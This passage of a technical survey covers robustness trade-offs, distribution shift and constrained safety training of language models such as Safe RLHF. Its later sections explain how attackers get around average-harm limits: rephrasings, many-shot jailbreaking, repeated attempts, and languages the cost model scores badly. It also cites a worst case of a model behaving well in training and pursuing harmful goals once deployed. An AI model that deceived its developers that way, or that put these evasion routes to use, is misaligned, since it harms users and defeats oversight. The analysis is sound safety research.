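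| Training method | Unlabelled photographs | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| On attacked images | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| On attacked images, robust self-training | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | none | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, robust self-training | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

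When methods using the same data are compared, training on attacked images lowered ordinary accuracy by 7.9 points without extra photographs and by 4.6 points with half a million of them. Limited data therefore explain a good part of the loss.

Some kinds of robustness don't reduce ordinary accuracy. In one experiment, training against rotations of up to 30 degrees and small sideways movements raised accuracy under attack from 0.2% to 73.9%, and ordinary accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%. A slightly rotated photograph is a plausible new photograph, so training on it also helps with ordinary data.

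### Do ordinary and shifted accuracy rise together?

Developers may not need special methods if a more accurate model is also more accurate after a shift. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested this with more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on in-distribution data against its accuracy on shifted data, rescaling each accuracy a to Φ⁻¹(a) to spread out values near 0% and 100%. On many datasets the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, measures how closely the points fit it.

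| Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version of CIFAR-10 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet-V2, a newly collected version of ImageNet | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| The same, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Models usually scored lower on the shifted data, but those with higher ordinary accuracy rarely lost their lead. Longer training, more data or different settings moved a model along the line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy on shifted data. This pattern is far more regular than the total variation bound requires, since that bound allows two equally accurate models to have very different accuracies after a shift.

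These results are compatible with a trade-off. The trade-off curve describes the best models in a given class, and most trained models fall short of it. A better network or more data can improve both accuracies by bringing a model closer to the curve or by moving the curve itself. Raising one accuracy has to lower the other only when the model is already on the curve.

The line also does not hold on Camelyon17, the cell images, which is the case closest to the two hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% at a new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread, and strong data augmentation only reduced it. This spread may help explain why the two invariance studies described earlier reported such different results for ordinary training on this dataset.

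Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found conditions that reverse the positive relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on shifted data. They trained over 400 networks on satellite images in which region was misleadingly linked to the label, and gave each image a 50% chance of label noise. Among networks that had memorised all the noisy labels, those with higher ordinary accuracy had lower accuracy on shifted data. The two accuracies rose together when there was no label noise, and did so less closely when there was noise but the networks had not fully memorised it.

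A model can memorise a wrong label only by using features that are irrelevant to the task. Suppose a linear classifier gives an input a score of 1, where any score above 0 is correct, and puts a weight of 0.01 on each of many irrelevant features. If a shift moves each of these features by an average of 0.5 in the harmful direction, 200 of them reduce the score to 0. With 400, an error is almost certain, even if the individual movements vary with a standard deviation of 1. In simulations with noisy labels, more training data raised ordinary accuracy but lowered shifted accuracy, because the model had more wrong labels to memorise.

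The 50% noise rate is high and the misleading link was deliberate, so this is evidence that the line can reverse, but not that it often does. Sanyal and colleagues report that earlier tests by Wenzel and colleagues and by Teney and colleagues found the usual relationship in most datasets but not all. Miller and colleagues tested models from 2021 or earlier on image tasks, so the same lines may not hold for current language models.

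Even a perfect line would predict only accuracy, and a safe model can be less accurate than an unsafe one. At hospital B, the threshold that meets the 5% limit misclassifies 39.5% of all patients. The most accurate threshold misclassifies only 31%, but it misses 31% of the sick patients. A hospital that cares about missed patients therefore has to measure the miss rate directly.

### Exempting a small share of perturbations

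In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) reduce the loss of ordinary accuracy by relaxing the reliability requirement. Developers choose a distribution over the possible perturbations, such as the uniform one, and a small fraction ρ. The model counts as failing on an input only if it misclassifies more than a fraction ρ of that input's perturbed versions.

This small exemption makes a large difference when inputs have many values. Suppose two equally common classes follow normal distributions with means 4 apart and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and a perturbation may move an input by up to 1. Only movement towards the other class does harm. If inputs have 3,072 values, as CIFAR-10 photographs do, 99% of random perturbations move an input less than 0.05 in that direction. The lowest possible failure rate is 2.3% without perturbations, 2.5%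 if the model must withstand 99% of them, and 15.9% if it must withstand them all.

Robey and colleagues prove that as the number of values grows, the gap between the first two rates shrinks to zero for any fixed positive ρ, but not for ρ = 0. In this balanced example the same classifier is best by all three measures, so the figures show how hard each requirement is to meet, not how much ordinary accuracy is lost by meeting it.

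Training such a model involves drawing random perturbations of each input and lowering the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of them. This average is the CVaR from the section on shift sets. The middle column of results gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images that a model classified correctly under at least 99% of random perturbations.

| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Correct under 99% of perturbations | Accuracy under attack |
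|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| On attacked images | 84.4% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| DALE | 84.8% | 82.9% | 50.0% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

The method lowers ordinary accuracy by only 0.6 points and scores best on its own measure, but it does not protect against an attacker, who will look for the perturbations it exempts. It suits random disturbances such as sensor noise. A new scanner, however, changes every image in the same way, so if that change is among the exempted 1%, the model may fail on most images from the scanner.

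### Relaxing a limit until the gain no longer justifies it

Developers often pick a limit before they know what it will cost. Hounie and colleagues let the training program adjust it. The limit c may rise by u, at a cost h(u) that the developers choose:

$$
\min_{\theta,\ u\ge0}\ R(\theta)+h(u)\quad\text{subject to}\quad G(\theta)\le c+u
$$

Resilient constrained learning, named after ecosystems that adapt to disruption, relaxes the limit until the next small step would reduce risk by no more than it increases the relaxation penalty h(u). At that point h′(u) equals the multiplier, which is the rate at which risk falls along the trade-off curve as the limit is relaxed.

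Suppose the marginal penalty for relaxing hospital A's 5% limit starts near zero and rises by 0.4 with each percentage point of relaxation. The first small step reduces error at a rate of 1.32 points per point of relaxation. That rate falls as the limit rises. At a limit of 7%, the rate and the marginal penalty are both 0.8, so the program stops. A's error has fallen from 20.6% to 18.5%. With the same penalty function, a 5% limit at B would rise to 7.9%, because the rate of error reduction falls more slowly there.

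In this example, h is quadratic. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues describe a resilient version of their transformer constraints and show that, with a quadratic h, the best relaxation is the multiplier divided by a constant, so the program needs no separate search for it. A linear h has a constant slope, which brings back the fixed penalty as long as the model is at or over the original limit. Boero and colleagues clip the multipliers, which amounts to using a linear h for each input.

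A quadratic cost tends to spread the relaxation across the limits, relaxing those that are harder to meet by more. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) applies this to fine-tuning language models with a limit for every training example. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) uses resilient limits because there may be no model that meets strict ones, and *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses them when nobody can specify suitable limits before training.

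Relaxing a poorly chosen limit can improve accuracy. Hounie and colleagues trained digit classifiers to withstand several transformations, with the same limit for each. On randomly shifted digits, the strict limits lowered accuracy from 94.6% to 93.7%, while the resilient version, which relaxes the limits, reached 95.2%.

The gains from relaxing a constraint may come at the expense of the people it was meant to protect. In another experiment, many clients, such as hospitals, trained a shared model without pooling their data, under a limit on how far each client's loss could exceed the average. The program relaxed this limit most for clients with many examples from rare classes. The researchers ranked the clients by accuracy under each method and compared the accuracies at each rank. Accuracy was higher than under the strict limit at between 77% and 94% of ranks, by at most 4.8 points. The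 largest drop in accuracy at any rank was between 9.1 and 23.3 points, depending on the dataset and the degree of imbalance.

### Who should set the level?

With resilient learning, developers still have to decide how heavily to penalize relaxing a limit, and they learn the final limit only after training. That may be acceptable if the original limit was a guess, but a hospital with a legal maximum of 5% cannot accept 7%.

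Singh and colleagues would let doctors choose between average and worst-case performance. They point out that the choice depends on values as well as facts. A choice that developers fix in advance may also stop being right when a new doctor takes over.

This is a strong argument for letting hospitals choose among models that meet any legal limit. But patients bear the consequences of a missed diagnosis, and a hospital short of staff may prefer fewer false alarms, so a regulator has reason to set that limit. Developers can help both hospitals and regulators by publishing the trade-off curve in terms that doctors use. At A's 5% limit, finding one more sick patient adds about 3.6 false alarms when half the patients are sick. In a screening programme where one person in 100 is sick, the same threshold adds about 360 false alarms for each extra sick patient found, so doctors there may reasonably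 want a different limit.

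## Do constraints keep language models safe on unfamiliar inputs?

Developers of language models face a trade-off like the one hospitals face. A chatbot that answers every request will sometimes help with a crime, but refusing every request would make it harmless and useless. Several research groups therefore train chatbots to be as helpful as possible while keeping harm below a set limit. Once a chatbot is in use, people send it prompts unlike those in training, sometimes to get around the limit.

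### The standard problem

A language model π turns a prompt x into a probability distribution over answers y. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model r, to predict which answer people prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get high rewards. The constrained version adds a cost model c, which scores harm:

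$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_\pi\quad & \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\,y\sim\pi}\big[c(x,y)\big]\le d
\end{aligned}
$$

D is the distribution of training prompts, and π_ref is the reference model, usually the language model before this stage. Maximising a learned reward alone tends to make answers worse, so the KL term penalises the model for moving away from the reference. Its weight β is a fixed penalty coefficient, while d is a constraint level.

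For a multiplier λ, the best possible model has a simple formula:

$$
\pi_\lambda(y\,|\,x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\,|\,x)\,\exp\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)
$$

Suppose every prompt asks for something dangerous, and the model can only comply or refuse. Complying has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, refusing has a reward and cost of 0, and β is 0.5. The reference model complies half the time. Training without a constraint raises this to 88%. With a limit of 10%, the multiplier is 2.10 and the model complies 10% of the time.

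The formula achieves this by dividing the odds of complying by nine, whatever the prompt. If users find a phrasing that makes the reference model comply 90% of the time, the constrained model complies half the time, even though the limit still holds for the training prompts. A real network only approximates the formula and may do better or worse on new phrasings, but the constrained problem does not cover them.

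### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. If a model is asked how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. The workers agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. They also labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. A cost model learns from both the rankings and the labels, so a positive score means "harmful" and a negative one "harmless".

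The researchers originally wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. This is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead and adjusted the multiplier during training.

They trained Alpaca-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, in three rounds, each using new human judgements of the current model's answers. From the second round on, researchers also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers (red teaming). On the evaluation prompts, the share of answers that crowdworkers marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also rated the final model as more helpful. Both the new data and the constraint contributed to this result, so it does not isolate the effect of the constraint.

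Dai and colleagues tested the adjusted multiplier more directly by comparing it with seven fixed penalty coefficients, from 0.01 to 100, with GPT-4 judging the answers. The very low and very high coefficients improved one goal at the expense of the other. Coefficients of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still improved the model less than the adjusted multiplier did. The grid was coarse, so an untested value might have done as well.

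### Computing the multiplier before training

In theory, a suitable fixed coefficient exists. If π can be any distribution, the averages are linear in π and the KL term is convex, so the problem is convex. It then has no duality gap, provided some model strictly satisfies the limit. The KL term also makes the best model for each multiplier unique, which rules out ties like the one in the cosine problem.

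Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, use this to find the multiplier without training the language model. Substituting the formula for π_λ into the Lagrangian leaves a convex function of λ alone:

$$
D(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\ln\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\,(c(x,y)-d)}{\beta}\Big)\Big]
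$$

Both averages use only the reference model's answers, so developers can generate and score those answers once, find the λ that minimises D(λ), and then train the language model once with that λ fixed. In the published version, the limit is how much the average safety score must improve on the reference model's.

Huang and colleagues estimated the function from 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and trained models for eight margins. The measured improvements were close to the predicted ones. But Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, found in tests that the one-shot method fell short of small margins and overshot large ones. A network cannot represent every distribution, so a multiplier that is right for the ideal problem may be wrong for the network.

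They therefore alternate between training the model and adjusting the multiplier, using fresh answers from the current model each time. Let ν measure how far the network may be from representing any given distribution. They prove that the duality gap is at most a multiple of ν, and that at the best multiplier the trained model's average cost is within a multiple of √ν of the ideal solution's. Elenter and colleagues found the same square-root dependence for constrained learning in general. The result assumes that averages over prompts are exact and that training finds the best parameters for each multiplier.

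In tests with margins from 3 to 9, this method came closer to the requested improvement than the one-shot method. It also generally met constraints on harmlessness and humour at the same time. As both margins rose from 0.2 to 1.0, the gain in helpfulness fell from 1.11 to slightly below zero.

### Learning from comparisons without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, extend it to the constrained problem. They train one model on comparisons of helpfulness, then train a second on comparisons of harm, using the first model's probabilities in place of a reward. This saves memory because they train two models, whereas Safe RLHF trains three.

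They prove that the violation shrinks towards zero with more training rounds, more comparisons and more safety labels, provided the comparisons cover the answers that the trained models give. But the theory treats each pair of prompt and answer as unrelated to the others. Comparisons for one prompt therefore provide no information about a rephrasing of it, and the bound grows with the number of possible pairs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible answers of 20 words, so the theorem describes what would happen with almost unlimited data and gives no useful bound for a real model.

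A second algorithm collects new comparisons where coverage is poor. Its bound no longer depends on the coverage of the original data, but it still depends on the number of possible pairs.

The guarantee applies to a model drawn at random from those that training produced. The experiments used two simpler versions. One fixed the multiplier at a value between 1 and 4, and the other adjusted it using an existing cost model.

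### A guarantee for the last model

Developers normally deploy the last model from a training run, but if training oscillates, that model may come from a bad point in the oscillation. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) reduces the oscillation by updating the multiplier with 2gₜ − gₜ₋₁ instead of gₜ, the multiplier's current gradient. This adds the latest change in the gradient to the update, much as a PI controller does.

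If π can be any distribution, the bound on the last model's distance from the optimum provably shrinks by a constant factor at each step. A real network is guaranteed only to get near the optimum, and how near depends on the errors in each update.

In a toy problem with two possible answers, one of them capped at 30% probability, the plain updates kept oscillating while the new ones converged. The new method also gave better safety and helpfulness scores with a seven-billion-parameter model. However, Li and colleagues deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make the plain method unstable. The test suggests that their method tolerates poorly chosen step sizes, but it doesn't show an advantage over a well-tuned plain method.

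### A safety test with a stated confidence

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) add a Seldonian safety test of the model's average cost on held-out prompts. They train the model under a stricter limit than they need so that it is more likely to pass.

They prove the usual Seldonian guarantee, with failure probability δ, by assuming that the sample average is normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples. Sampling error is then a small problem. In one experiment they held out 4,000 prompts, and if the costs had a standard deviation of 10, the test would add only about 0.26 to the measured average for 95% confidence.

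In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and an allowed failure rate of δ = 10%, the new method never returned an unsafe model. If its true failure rate were 10%, the chance of 30 independent successes would be 4%, so the result fits the theorem. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials do not show how well the test catches unsafe models. In another experiment with five increasingly strict limits, Safe RLHF met the first three and the new method met all five, in one run each. GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts and judged the new method's answer less harmful for 46 and more harmful for 29, with 25 ties.

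### New prompts and attacks

The theorem of Chittepu and colleagues requires the prompts in use to have the same distribution as those in training. They acknowledge that types of harmful prompts that were rare in training may become common, and that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection. The other methods have the same limitation, because their constraints also average over a fixed distribution of prompts.

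| Study | Largest model, parameters | Test prompts | What judged harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | 7 billion | 14 harm categories, public datasets, held-back red-team prompts | crowdworkers, GPT-4, cost model |
| Huang and colleagues | 7 billion | held-back part of the training dataset, Safe RLHF prompts | cost model used in training, GPT-4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 7 billion | held-back parts of the training datasets | models used in training, a GPT model |
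| Du and colleagues | 7 billion | held-back part of the training dataset, TruthfulQA | cost model, GPT-4 |
| Li and colleagues | 7 billion | training dataset's own test prompts | cost model used in training |
| Chittepu and colleagues | 3 billion | held-out prompts, Safe RLHF prompts | cost model used in training, GPT-4 |

Most of these prompts are new to the model but come from familiar sources. The clearest exception is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. Du and colleagues' models scored best on it, but the cost model used to evaluate them was trained on a different kind of prompt. TruthfulQA also contains few requests for dangerous help, so a good score on it is weak evidence that a model handles such requests safely.

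The red-team prompts in Safe RLHF are closer to real attacks. Dai and colleagues kept 10% of them out of training for the evaluation. Because the other 90% came from the same red-teaming sessions, attacks using a new technique would be a harder test.

All the models in the table are also far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and Zhang and colleagues call for tests on larger models. Chittepu and colleagues say that Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, uses a safety model as a constraint, but elsewhere in the same paper they describe Llama 2's method as a heuristic combination of two scores, which is closer to a penalty.

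Even a valid limit on average harm offers little protection against an attacker. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, and attackers then discover a phrasing that always produces one. If one prompt in 10,000 uses that phrasing, the overall rate rises by only about 0.01 percentage points. The total variation bound correctly implies that the average will barely change, even though every attack succeeds.

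According to *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), arguments about average behaviour give little assurance when an attacker can force a model into rare, unsafe states. The agenda also lists failures that theory cannot yet explain, including many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying. It describes most current explanations of such failures as after-the-fact stories rather than theories that could have predicted them.

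A model may also behave differently in use than in tests. In the worst case AISI describes, a model behaves as its developers want throughout training and pursues harmful goals only once deployed.

### Errors in the cost model

A constraint limits a cost model's score, which may differ from the harm people would see. In the first round of Safe RLHF, the cost model correctly classified 95.6% of test answers as safe or unsafe. In the next two rounds, which included red-team prompts and answers from a safer language model, accuracy was 84.5% and 85.9%. The cost models agreed with people only about three quarters of the time when ranking two answers by harm.

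Chittepu and colleagues define harm as the cost model's score, so their theorem does not account for errors in the cost model. Huang and colleagues do account for them, and prove that the true safety improvement falls short of the required margin by at most a multiple of the cost model's typical error. But they measure that error on the reference model's answers, and training changes which answers the model gives.

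Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times, and the cost model underestimates its cost by 10 points. By the theorem's measure, the typical error is 0.14. If training makes this answer appear 10% of the time, the true average cost is one point higher than the cost model's estimate. The multiple in the theorem would have to be at least 7 to cover this gap. Training also favours such an answer if it earns a high reward, because its harm does not count against it.

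The same can happen in a language that the cost model handles badly. In the comply-or-refuse example, suppose the cost model assigns complying in that language a cost of 0.2 instead of 1. With the multiplier still at 2.10, the formula gives a model that complies with 76% of dangerous requests in that language, compared with 10% in the original language.

Dai and colleagues reduce the problem by collecting new judgements of the current model's answers in every round. This keeps the cost model's training data closer to the answers it has to score, although each round of training changes those answers again. Their 2.45% figure is persuasive partly because people judged the final model's answers directly.

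### Rare or severe harm

A limit on average cost, like other limits on an average, allows frequent violations. The Safe RLHF cost model uses the logistic function to turn a score into a probability of harm, so a score of 1 means a 73% chance that people would call the answer harmful. If 90% of a model's answers score 1 and the rest score −9, the average is zero and the model meets a limit of zero, although people would probably call about two thirds of its answers harmful. A stricter limit makes this less likely but still lets very safe answers offset dangerous ones. AISI similarly notes that when training continues during use, a bound on average performance still permits individual errors.

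*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, a method by Chittepu and colleagues that constrains the whole distribution of costs, not just their average. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates an answer.

*Every Sample Counts* instead sets limits for individual prompts. It starts from a helpful but unsafe model and looks for the model closest to it that satisfies

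$$
\begin{aligned}
\pi_\theta(\text{refusal}\,|\,x)&\ge\varepsilon_U\quad\text{for almost every unsafe prompt } x, \\
\pi_\theta(\text{refusal}\,|\,x)&\le\varepsilon_H\quad\text{for almost every safe prompt } x.
\end{aligned}
$$

The second constraint keeps the model from refusing harmless requests. Each training prompt has its own multiplier, so good behaviour on common prompts cannot offset a failure on a rare one. In experiments with small language models, this approach reduced the largest violations and mostly preserved performance.

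"Almost every" again refers to the training distribution, so the constraint does not cover new kinds of attack. If the required refusal rate is below 100%, repeated attempts can also succeed. If a model refuses a request 95% of the time, a user who sends it 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer that is not a refusal.

### Safety after further fine-tuning

Developers and their customers often fine-tune a model again after safety training, for example on legal documents. The new data may contain nothing about dangerous requests, yet the model's answers to them can change.

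*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes limiting this change with coupled constraints on the model's weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes from an input. A limit on the weights applies to every prompt but controls the answers only indirectly. Limiting the activations controls the answers more directly, but developers can check activations only on the prompts they have. Other methods cited in the paper keep fine-tuning within a narrow "safety basin" or alter the weights after fine-tuning.

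AISI's agenda includes the question of how quickly models forget safety constraints during continued fine-tuning, and whether anyone can prove an upper bound on that rate. AISI says it knows of no earlier work on this question.

The KL inequality from the section on shifted data partly answers this question. Suppose the original model gives harmful answers to 1% of a set of dangerous requests. If the fine-tuned model's KL divergence from the original averages at most 0.1 on those requests, its rate of harmful answers is at most 8%. Developers could impose that limit as a constraint during fine-tuning. The constraint has to cover dangerous requests as well as legal documents, because a small divergence on the documents does not guarantee a small divergence on the requests. The bound then also holds for new requests from the same distribution, up to sampling error.

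The guarantee also depends on which model the developers compare with. If they fine-tune five times and each time allow a divergence of 0.02 from the previous version, each step can raise the rate of harmful answers by up to 10 percentage points, so the guarantee allows a rise of up to 50 points in total. Comparing every version with the original model avoids this accumulation.

These bounds depend on how much the model's answers have changed, whereas AISI's question is about speed. Answering it would require a bound on how much a given number of fine-tuning steps can change the answers to prompts outside the fine-tuning data.
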